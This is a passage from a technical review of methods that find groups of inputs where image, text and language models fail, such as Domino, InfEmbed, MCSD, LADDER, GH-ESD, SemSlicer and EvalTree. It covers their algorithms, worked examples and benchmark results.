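Domino fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each example belongs to each group, given the current descriptions of the groups. The second updates each group's description, weighting each example by its probability of belonging to that group. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

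Suppose a classifier has to label photographs as "car" or "other", and 100 of the photographs show cars. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers. The first is 0.9 for every car, and the second tends to be higher when the car looks old. Partway through the fitting, Domino describes two groups:

- Group A has 80% of the photographs. The second number averages 0, and the classifier calls 5% of the group "other".
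- Group B has 20% of the photographs. The second number averages 0.5, and the classifier calls 50% of the group "other".

In both groups the second number has a standard deviation of 0.2. Now take a photograph whose second number is 0.2 and which the classifier called "other". Its position fits A better. Multiplying each group's share by the height of its bell curve at 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.607 = 0.485 for A and 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.065 for B, so on position alone the photograph has a 12% chance of belonging to B. With γ = 1, Domino also multiplies by the frequency of the prediction "other", 0.05 in A and 0.5 in B. That gives 0.024 and 0.032, and the chance of B rises to 57%. (The true label is "car" in both groups, so it makes no difference.)

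With γ = 10, the value used in the published experiments, the odds in favour of B would exceed a billion to one. Real embeddings have far more than two numbers, and Domino keeps up to 128 after compression, so position counts for much more than it does in this example. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss to the embedding as an extra dimension often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

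Suppose the fit produces the groups described above. Every member of B has the true label "car", but the classifier gives only half of them that label, a gap of 50%. The gap in A is 5%, so Domino ranks B first. In the real experiments, Domino fitted 25 groups and returned those with the largest gaps.

To name B, Domino subtracts the average embedding of B's class from the average embedding of B. The average is (0.9, 0.5) for B and (0.9, 0.1) for all 100 cars, so the difference is (0, 0.4), which represents what sets B apart from other cars. For each phrase in a long list, Domino then multiplies this difference by the phrase's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. It returns the phrase with the highest total.

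| Phrase | Embedding | Score with B's average | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "vintage" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| "motorway" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.42 | −0.24 |

Because of the subtraction, Domino returns "vintage" instead of "car", which would describe every photograph in the class. The list of phrases came from the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia for ImageNet photographs, and from radiologists' reports for X-rays. If no phrase on the list fits the slice, Domino still returns the closest one.

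### Domino's results on planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one planted slice. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The researchers planted three types of slice: rare subclasses, correlations and noisy labels. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

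That figure probably understates how often Domino found a real weakness, since a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted. The researchers therefore also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted slice were random. Scores in those tests were often higher.

On photographs, Domino's first choice of name was the correct name or a synonym for 41.0% of the correlation slices, 39.0% of the slices with noisy labels and 34.7% of the rare slices. The correct name was among its top ten phrases for about half of the slices or slightly more. That is a good result with thousands of phrases to choose from, but the first choice was still wrong for most slices.

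The researchers also tried a baseline that uses no embedding. It groups the examples by true and predicted label, which gives four groups for two labels, and returns each group as a slice. On correlation slices, this did better than Domino's mixture model in photographs and also did well in the medical data. It works because a classifier that relies on chest drains, for example, will mostly miss collapsed lungs without one, so the group "collapsed lung, predicted healthy" is already most of the slice. Correlation slices made up more than half of the benchmark (706 of 1,235 cases), and a developer looking for slices of this kind should try this simple baseline first.

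Domino's advantage was on the other two types, rare and noisy slices. In photographs, its mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.639 on these slices, about double the score of GEORGE, the next best method, although all the methods used the same CLIP embeddings.

### PlaneSpot and InfEmbed

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 again used information from inside the classifier. PlaneSpot, introduced by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the classifier's embedding to two numbers and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct label as a third. It then fits an ordinary mixture model to these three numbers and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours failures that are both severe and common.

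Plumb and colleagues also wanted a test in which they knew every slice the classifier failed on. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect whether a square was present, but gave the training images in one to three chosen slices the wrong labels. The classifiers then got almost everything right outside those slices and almost everything wrong inside them. A method "discovered" a slice if it found groups that each drew at least 80% of their images from the slice and together covered at least 80% of it. The researchers repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large image collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

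| Method | Share of slices discovered, shapes | Share of slices discovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Barlow fits a decision tree to embeddings from a specially trained image model. Even with the easier criterion, the best method missed more than half of the planted slices in photographs. All four methods did worse when a classifier had several error slices, and a large part of their failures on shapes came from merging two slices into one group. Domino's benchmark had tested each classifier for one planted slice, so it may have made the problem look easier than it is. When the photographs had only one slice and it was fairly broad, Domino did better than PlaneSpot.

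Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead consider a group of errors coherent if the classifier is "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the test example's loss if the classifier had been trained without that training example. Two test images belong together if training on the same images lowers or raises their loss.

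A list of influences has as many entries as there are training examples, so InfEmbed, their method, compresses it to about 100 numbers and clusters those. If one considers only the classifier's last layer, the similarity of two test examples works out as

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × x·x′.

Here x and x′ are the classifier's embeddings of the two examples, y and y′ are their true labels, written as lists with a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and p and p′ are the predicted probabilities. Two examples are similar if the classifier gives them similar embeddings and errs on them in the same direction. Domino needs the weight γ to balance these two kinds of similarity, whereas here the balance follows from the definition of influence.

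On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. For rare slices in photographs, it scored 0.65 against Domino's 0.40. The exception was noisy labels in recordings of brain activity, where Domino scored 0.90 and InfEmbed 0.81. Wang and colleagues also recreated part of the test with shapes. InfEmbed found 91% of the slices and PlaneSpot 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups matched no planted slice, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

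InfEmbed can also identify training images that contributed to a failure. In one ImageNet group, the classifier often mislabelled both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most increased the loss on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. A person still has to notice the clock hand. InfEmbed also needs access to the classifier's parameters and training data, whereas Domino needs only the classifier's predictions and so also works on a commercial product.

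### Manifold compactness

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure a group's coherence directly, whereas the methods so far encourage it indirectly, by clustering. They link each input to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding and count how many of those neighbours belong to the same group as the input. The group's manifold compactness is the average of these counts, from 0 to 10. "Manifold" refers to the idea that real images fill only a thin, curved part of the embedding space, so that chains of near neighbours measure similarity better than straight-line distance. Unlike precision-at-10, manifold compactness doesn't require knowing the true slices.

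Their method, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ·Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards links within the group. A cap on the total weight, usually 1% or 5% of the data, stops the group from growing too large. Because MCSD uses only the loss, it can also examine models that are not classifiers. When Yu and colleagues applied it to a system that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, it returned scenes at night.

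They compared four methods on the 886 publicly available cases from Domino's benchmark. The figures are precision-at-10, in per cent:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weaker evidence because MCSD partly optimises for compactness. In a separate test on CelebA, both methods looked for failures among people with blond hair. The classifier's accuracy was 76.4% for blond people overall, 33.8% in MCSD's group and 34.6% in Domino's. All the images in a random sample from MCSD's group showed men, compared with just over half in a sample from Domino's, so a person would find MCSD's group much easier to interpret. MCSD took 39 seconds to search about 3,000 images, while Domino took 1.3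 seconds.

PlaneSpot ranked first in the paper that introduced it but last in Yu and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues gave the competing methods CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot was designed to use the classifier's own, which may partly explain why it ranked lower. The two tests also differ in how the researchers planted the slices and in what counts as finding one. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a new classifier. These scores also don't measure whether people draw the right conclusion from a group, which a user study of Domino and PlaneSpot examined separately.

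### Names that come from the classifier itself

Domino names a group with a model that has no connection to the classifier, so the name describes what the images share, which may not be what caused the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CelebA in which Domino attributed errors on a group of women's faces to the concept "man".

The alternative, CB-SLICE, requires a concept bottleneck model. This kind of classifier first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "lake" for photographs of birds, and then predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes the inputs that the classifier gets wrong and clusters them by its scores for the concepts that most affect its answers. It then names each cluster by testing which concepts, if switched on or off, would do most to move an input out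 of the cluster.

The names can distinguish between two kinds of failure. In one test, the classifier had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it had misread the right-hand 3 as a 2, so it had failed to recognise a concept. In another group, it had recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The training images had usually shown pairs of ones in red, and these examples were not red. More varied images of the digit 3 would help with the first failure, and more pairs of ones in other colours would help with the second.

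A group of misclassified birds shows why the detail matters. The classifier had to separate land birds from water birds, and most water birds in the training data appeared against water. It misclassified these land birds, photographed on a lake, because of the water background combined with a wrong prediction of "medium size", a description that applied almost only to water birds. A developer who found them among the errors would probably blame the background alone, but the classifier got about 80% of land birds on water right.

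On four datasets with planted slices, CB-SLICE had an average precision-at-10 between 0.83 and 1.00 when the two stages of the classifier were trained together, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same classifiers. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE benefits from clustering only the errors, which keeps correctly classified inputs from interfering with the search. But CB-SLICE also had a large advantage over Domino because its concepts included the attributes that defined most of the planted slices, such as the background behind a bird or the colour red, and the classifier had learned to predict them from labelled examples. Relying on these labels gives up much of the original aim of finding slices that nobody has labelled. For example, CB-SLICE could not have named chest drains if they had been missing from the list of concepts.

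### What an embedding can hide

The choice of embedding limits which slices any of these methods can find, because no clustering algorithm can separate two kinds of input that the embedding places on top of each other. As Sohoni and colleagues argue, a slice with more errors can't be completely hidden in the classifier's own embedding. But the slice may differ only in lying closer to the wrong label, and an algorithm that detects this difference can still mix the slice with all the other inputs that are difficult for the classifier.

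This happened with the blond men in CelebA. With the classifier's own embedding, GEORGE's best-matching cluster contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. With embeddings from BiT, a large image model trained on other data, they made up 93% of the best-matching cluster. A developer looking through the first cluster would probably not have noticed that the problem was with men, but it would have been obvious in the second. On the other three datasets, however, GEORGE did better with the classifier's own embedding.

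Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, across the photographs in their benchmark, CLIP and BiT embeddings both beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10, but the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it in its embedding, but the embedding need not represent a rare or mislabeled subclass. CLIP and BiT scored equally, which suggests that CLIP's training on text did little to help find slices in these tests. The clearest benefit of that training was that it let Domino name the slices.

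An outside embedding can also miss features that matter. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, Spotlight did better than Domino on simple shapes but worse on photographs. In further experiments, they traced part of this reversal to CLIP, the outside embedding Domino uses, which was probably trained on many photographs like those in COCO but few pictures like the synthetic ones. The methods that used the classifier's own embedding were also less sensitive to which features defined a slice. Every method did worse when the defining feature was the square's position in the picture.

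Changing the embedding matters less when the slice is conspicuous. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on CelebA with three different embeddings, and each time it found a coherent group of blond people on which the classifier was about 30% accurate. Running a method with several embeddings takes little compute, and a group that appears in more than one is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But d'Eon and colleagues warn that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the embedding may hide the failure. The validation data may also contain no examples of it.

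Medical images are harder, since general models such as CLIP were trained on few of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own cross-modal embeddings on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In the tests with simulated predictions, these embeddings reached a precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for the best image-only embedding. They note that the approach assumes the text mentions the attributes that might matter. If radiologists rarely wrote down that a patient had a chest drain, the reports would do little to help the embedding separate those images from others.

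## Language models that propose where a classifier fails

Domino finds a group of errors first and names it afterwards, and the name often doesn't fit. Other methods start with a claim in words, such as "this classifier misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain". They test it by sorting labelled images into those that fit the description and those that don't, then comparing the two error rates. Language models can propose hundreds of such claims, and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do much of the sorting.

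### Clues in captions and medical reports

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, look for these claims in text that radiologists or captioning programs have written. If a classifier depends on chest drains, then reports on the kind of X-ray it gets right should mention drains more often. LADDER works through one class at a time, for example all the collapsed lungs:

1. Convert the classifier's embedding of each image into a position in a cross-modal embedding, using a linear formula fitted to the training images.
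2. Average the positions of the images that the classifier gets right, and subtract the average for those it gets wrong.
3. Compare this difference with every sentence in a collection of texts and keep the closest sentences, 100 for medical images and 200 for photographs.
4. Give the sentences to a language model and ask which attributes the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, the language model also writes five sentences describing images that have it.
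5. Score every image for each attribute by how well its position matches the average embedding of the five sentences.
6. Take the images with low scores, which presumably lack the attribute. They form an error slice if their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

The texts don't have to describe the images the classifier is tested on. Ghosh and colleagues tested a classifier on the public X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had studied, but took the sentences from a separate collection of reports. Several of the closest sentences mentioned chest tubes, another name for chest drains. The language model, GPT-4o, proposed chest tubes as an attribute, although its instructions contained no hint of them. The classifier recognised about 98% of the collapsed lungs in X-rays that scored high for chest tubes and 31% of those in X-rays that scored low.

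LADDER probably exaggerates this gap. The score in step 5 comes from the classifier's own embedding, which also determines the classifier's answer. The attributes come from sentences that LADDER chose because they pointed towards correctly classified images. A misclassified image is therefore likely to score low for almost any attribute on the list, whatever the image shows.

Results for ImageNet photographs of stethoscopes fit this explanation. Five different attributes, including a brand name, a medical setting and the presence of children, split the photographs in much the same way, with accuracy of 51% to 58% without the attribute and 88% to 95% with it. Ghosh and colleagues also had real labels for the chest drains. On collapsed lungs labelled as having no drain, the same type of classifier was 60.3% accurate, about twice the 31% found using LADDER's scores, so the scores seem to exaggerate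 a real weakness.

A language model can also propose relations that a list of keywords would miss. In one test, the researchers pasted a yellow box and a red box onto photographs of birds. In 95% of the training images of one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one. GPT-4o correctly proposed that the classifier relied on the relative position of the boxes, helped by captions that described where the boxes were.

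LADDER can use hospital records in place of captions. For a classifier that detects breast cancer, GPT-4o read the records of correctly classified patients and proposed attributes those patients shared. The researchers checked these attributes against the records themselves, which avoids the problem with the scores. The check revealed an accuracy gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. The language model reads only text, and using it for all the experiments cost about $28.

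### Enumerating generated attributes

LADDER needs suitable text. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) instead uses a multimodal version of GPT to turn the images into a table of attributes. An algorithm can then search this table much as SliceLine searches recorded data.

GPT first proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Chen and colleagues show it pairs of images and ask how the images differ. They also ask which attributes could make two similar classes harder to tell apart. GPT then makes a fixed list of tags for each attribute, such as "white" and "brown" for colour, and gives every image one tag per attribute.

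Like SliceLine, HiBug2 saves time by skipping search branches that are too small, which for HiBug2 means fewer than ten images. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking each combination separately. Finally, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the classifier does better than on a broader version of that slice.

Chen and colleagues tried this on five ImageNet bear classes, including teddy bears. They counted a slice as an error slice if accuracy on it was more than 20 percentage points below average. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small image classifier, and 499 for CLIP. One ResNet18 slice consisted of white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier tended to confuse with polar bears.

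A developer can understand each of these descriptions but can't act on a thousand of them, and many must overlap. Some will also describe groups where accuracy is low only by chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy will be more than 20 points below that on about 5% of random groups of ten images.

The same table can also be used to check whether several models fail on the same slices. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices for each model and found an overlap of 86% among four object detectors but only 31% among three classifiers. They suggest that the detectors fail on images that are hard for any model, while a classifier's failures depend more on its training data.

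### Objects and their surroundings

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. It can miss an object or report one that isn't there, often because of the surroundings. Separate tags describe these cases poorly. For example, a developer who sees only the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" can't tell that the bicycle is behind a person.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole phrases as hypotheses about where a classifier fails. A language model produces some of them by listing what might go wrong, given only a description of the task. For the others, a vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into phrases.

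To test a phrase, GH-ESD shows a vision-language model a marked region of an image and asks whether the phrase applies. Before answering, the model assigns a number z to each possible next word. GH-ESD converts the numbers for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)).

In one comparison, these scores had an average precision of 0.47, against 0.23 when the model had to state a number itself.

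GH-ESD then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It considers only regions with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line within a window that slides along the list. If the steepest line is steep enough, the phrase counts as an error slice. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend. Some phrases could pass by luck, because one steep window is enough and a window may contain as few as five regions. A stricter version, which uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance, gave almost the same results.

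Zhang and colleagues wanted to test against real failures of detectors instead of planted ones, so they built a benchmark called GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects instead of boxing them, on about 12,000 public images of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, 21 for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which slice. On the detection half, GH-ESD did better than HiBug2:

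| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-at-10, all errors | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision-at-10, missed objects | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Precision-at-10, false detections | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Number of slices reported | 3,666 | 102 |
| Share of reported slices that match an expert's slice | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Share of the experts' slices found | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The shorter list is probably the most useful improvement, since a developer can read 102 descriptions. However, the last two rows rely on the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses. The benchmark is also easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so methods did not have to separate the slices from errors that fit no pattern.

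GH-ESD's advantage over Domino almost disappears on two older tests for image classifiers, the blond-hair task on CelebA and Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 1.00 on both. Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, while LADDER scored 0.86 and 0.85. But LADDER's paper reports that LADDER beat Domino on every dataset, with the largest gains on medical images. Zhang and colleagues copied the competing scores from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain the conflicting results.

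*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps clustering as the first step and uses language models to explain the clusters. It embeds each of a detector's errors together with an area twice as large around it. In one example, the detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. After VISLIX clusters the errors, a vision-language model answers preset questions about each one. A language model then asks up to ten rounds of follow-up questions and summarises the likely cause for the whole cluster.

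VISLIX measures how badly the detector does on a cluster by counting the correct detections nearby in the embedding. This tests the cluster but not its explanation, which could be wrong even if the detector really is weak on that cluster. VISLIX therefore also lets an expert type a description and see how the detector does on matching images.

### Collecting every example that fits a description

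Often someone already suspects a weakness. For example, a developer notices that a classifier for toxic comments has flagged a few harmless remarks about Muslims and wants to know whether this happens in general. The groups that slice discovery methods return can be too narrow to show this, because the developer needs all the comments about Muslims, including those the classifier classifies correctly.

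*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, which finds the texts in a dataset that match a word or phrase supplied by the user. SemSlicer turns the word or phrase into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?", then picks eight varied texts from the dataset and has GPT-4 answer the question for each. A smaller, cheaper language model uses these eight examples to answer the question for every text in the dataset.

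Searching for keywords takes less compute but misses too many relevant texts. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about location. The researchers then read 30% of the relevant reviews and refined a search pattern by hand, but it still found only 65% of the relevant reviews.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four collections of text with existing slice labels. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a selection includes most of the matching texts and few others. The average was 71.6% for the best fully automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The automatic version scored 97% for book reviews, which made up 61% of one collection, but only 30% for comments that mention men, which made up 2.5% of another.

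Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were errors in the existing labels. The researchers inspected 40 texts from four slices that SemSlicer had included but the labels had excluded, and judged that 24 did belong. One of the 24 referred to "Pride" without using the word "gay".

Classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. SemSlicer's selections revealed all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Processing 6,000 texts took 13.5 minutes and cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for paid human annotators.

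A short description can still select the wrong inputs. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". After looking at them, the researcher realised that the relevant texts were about imbalances of power, and searching for that phrase gave a much better selection.

### Asking people about the most uncertain cases

Some slices are hard to describe in a question. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses examples labelled by a person instead. The algorithm starts with a few of these examples and trains a small model to predict which texts are in the slice. The person then labels the text with the least certain prediction, and the algorithm adds it to the examples and trains the model again.

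They tested this on a public collection of online comments, using embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1. The slices included comments about women, comments about Christians, and comments that readers disagreed with. With a simple linear model, a few hundred labels were enough for the slices about women and Christians, which probably share a vocabulary, but the "disagree" slice was harder. On that slice, a small neural network reached its best accuracy, 85.8%, with 250 (2%) of the 12,504 available labels. Asking about uncertain comments worked better than asking about random ones.

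That accuracy is for deciding whether a comment belongs to the slice, and it is hard to judge without knowing the slice's size. If 20% of comments belonged, a model that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. People had defined all the slices beforehand, and the researchers didn't measure whether a toxicity classifier did worse on them. The experiment doesn't show that the method can find unsuspected weaknesses, but it does show that a person can convey a known concept with few labels, which would help extend a suspected error slice to a whole dataset.

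### A tree of capabilities

Language models also have error slices. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds such differences at any level of detail.

EvalTree uses a language model to describe the capability each question requires, then embeds and clusters these descriptions. It splits each cluster into smaller ones until each contains one question. The language model then summarises the capabilities in each branch, working from the bottom of the tree up. The resulting tree might run from "mathematics" through "algebra" to "abstract algebra". EvalTree builds it from the questions alone, before using any answers from the model being evaluated, so that model's errors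 can't influence how the questions are grouped.

The user then picks a threshold, such as 50% accuracy. Starting at the top, EvalTree uses a binomial test to check whether accuracy in a branch is significantly below the threshold. It reports the branch only if all its reasonably large sub-branches are significantly below the threshold too. Otherwise it checks the sub-branches in the same way. If a model fails at abstract algebra but does well at arithmetic, EvalTree reports abstract algebra rather than all of algebra.

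Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the large number of tests, and suggest choosing a stricter threshold instead. They checked the reported weaknesses on questions that EvalTree had not used, assigning each one to a branch by its embedding. Accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold on these questions too. The same was true when they built the tree from MATH and tested it on a separate set of college problems.

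The EvalTree paper compares its method with two others that also describe weaknesses in words. TextDiff gives a language model some questions that the tested model got right and some that it got wrong, and asks how they differ. QualEval sorts the questions into a single list of capabilities. The tested model was less accurate on new questions from EvalTree's weak branches than on new questions matching the weaknesses found by either other method. EvalTree also did better at recovering ten weaknesses planted in artificial test results. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

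A weak branch can also indicate a fault in the test. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. EvalTree found a branch about ethical and sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests in it were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Zeng and colleagues attributed the low ranking to the voting rather than to a weakness in GPT-4.

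### Wrong labels and missing ideas

The main advantage of starting with words is that anyone can test the result. A developer can take a hundred images, decide by hand which ones fit the description, and count the classifier's errors on those. This is much harder with a region of an embedding. In routine use, though, an auxiliary model sorts the images, and its labels can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change the average for a slice. This is true if the mistakes are random and the slice is large. Random mistakes mix the two groups, which makes a real gap look smaller but doesn't create a false one. This reasoning fails when the auxiliary model and the classifier have trouble with the same images, because the mistakes are then not random.

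Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and 800 of them show a chest drain. The classifier misses half of the blurred images and 5% of the rest, whether or not there is a drain. If 10% of the images in each group are blurred, the true error rate is 9.5% both with and without drains. Suppose also that the auxiliary model can't see drains in blurred images and labels all of those images "no drain". The "no drain" group then has 280 images and 59 errors, or 21%, while the error rate in the "drain" group is 5%. The developer would conclude that the classifier depends on drains and might collect more X-rays without them, when the real problem is blur.

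SemSlicer's false alarm was a mild case of this. A hate speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on texts about gay people, slightly better than its overall accuracy of 69.4%, but only 63.8% accurate on the texts that SemSlicer selected for this slice.

Mistakes shared by the detector and the vision-language model can also hide a weakness. If a person blocks so much of a bicycle that neither model can detect it, the vision-language model will leave it out of the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which then contains only the easier cases.

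The choice of sorting model matters a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues tried three sorting models in GH-ESD, precision-at-10 ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 on a set of photographs with planted correlations. Changing the language model that proposed the hypotheses made almost no difference, with scores between 0.67 and 0.69.

Similar scores from three language models may mean that they propose the same hypotheses. On the GESD benchmark, hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, while those drawn from the images reached 0.21. Most of GH-ESD's success there came from guesses made without looking at the data. Such guesses can be good. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy was 18.4% lower on slices that GPT had predicted without information about the classifier. But these guesses tend to cover weaknesses that an expert would expect, and experts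 chose the benchmark's slices.

A language model is less likely to propose a failure that makes sense only in hindsight. For example, few people would have thought to test for the confusion between vine snakes and clock hands that InfEmbed revealed. Clustering can find such a group because it doesn't need a description of it first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

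## Testing on generated and retrieved inputs outside the dataset

The methods so far look for failures among inputs in an existing dataset. If a test set has only three photographs of a fly on a flower, a tester can use a language model to form the hypothesis that the classifier fails on such photographs, but three images are too few to test it. An image generator can produce thousands more, and a search engine can find real ones on the web, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the dataset alone. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) add in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* that test sets become less useful as classifiers improve, because few errors are left to group and an algorithm can easily mistake a coincidence among them for a pattern.

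### Generating images, captioning the failures and generating more

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined two existing models, the image generator Imagen and the captioning model Flamingo. They used them to test ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a class such as "fly", the procedure is:

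1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails. This is the baseline failure rate. Only serious mistakes count, where the classifier's top three answers include neither the correct label nor a closely related one.
2. Sort the failures by the wrong label and group similar images together. This step is optional but saves computing time.
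3. Have the captioning model describe the failures in short sentences. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.
4. Generate new images from each caption and measure the failure rate again. Keep the caption if the rate is higher than the baseline.
5. Shorten the caption by testing each sentence separately and then dropping adjectives. In the example, this left "it is on a flower".

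In symbols, for a classifier f and a label y, the search is for a caption z such that

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y),

where the generator supplies the images x on both sides. Domino also names its groups, but it never tests the names. Here a caption that misses the cause of the failures will usually produce no more failures than the plain prompt, and step 4 removes it.

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label to track for each. The rates are in per cent:

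| Class | Added description | All failures, before → after | Wrong label | Wrong label, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.11 → 0.64 | Snow leopard | 0.00022 → 0.0032 |
| Fly | "it is on a flower" | 0.48 → 4.11 | Bee | 0.0014 → 0.72 |
| Crayfish | "it is in a net" | 0.93 → 6.31 | Chain-link fence | 0.00047 → 1.73 |

The classifier was about 500 times as likely to mislabel a fly as a bee when the fly was on a flower, although this happened in less than one in a hundred images. To measure such low rates, the researchers generated images until 20 received the wrong label. For ordinary Persian cats, this took 9.1 million images, far more than any labelled test set contains.

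The automatic search doesn't always find the worst case. Someone thinking of snow leopards might try images of a Persian cat walking in the snow, and the total failure rate on such images was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the caption the pipeline found.

All these images were synthetic, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from Google Image Search, with 30 images for each search. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees, and none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets "chain-link fence", and none of the other crayfish. These numbers are small. If flowers made no difference, both bee mistakes would still have a one-in-four chance of falling among the flower photographs. The corresponding chance for the four crayfish mistakes is about 6%.

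A second check covered 36 more pairs of true and wrong labels. It used 100 photographs per search and five copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random starting points. In six pairs, the classifiers made the predicted mistake on real photographs, and more often on those matching the discovered caption. For example, they labelled 10.3% of flying robins "hummingbird", compared with 1.1% of ordinary robins.

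In the other 30 pairs, the classifiers never made the predicted mistake on any photograph. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. That is plausible for rare mistakes, but in six of these pairs the failure rate on generated images was above 10%. For envelopes with a red dot, which the classifier took for ping-pong balls, it was 75%. A failure rate of even 10% on real photographs would almost certainly show up in 100 matching ones. Either the search engine found few matching photographs, or these failures depend heavily on how the generator renders objects.

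### A person steering the search

AdaVision, a tool by Gao and colleagues, retrieves real images from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion web images paired with text. A person starts with a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision finds the images whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of the text. The person then marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong and discards off-topic images.

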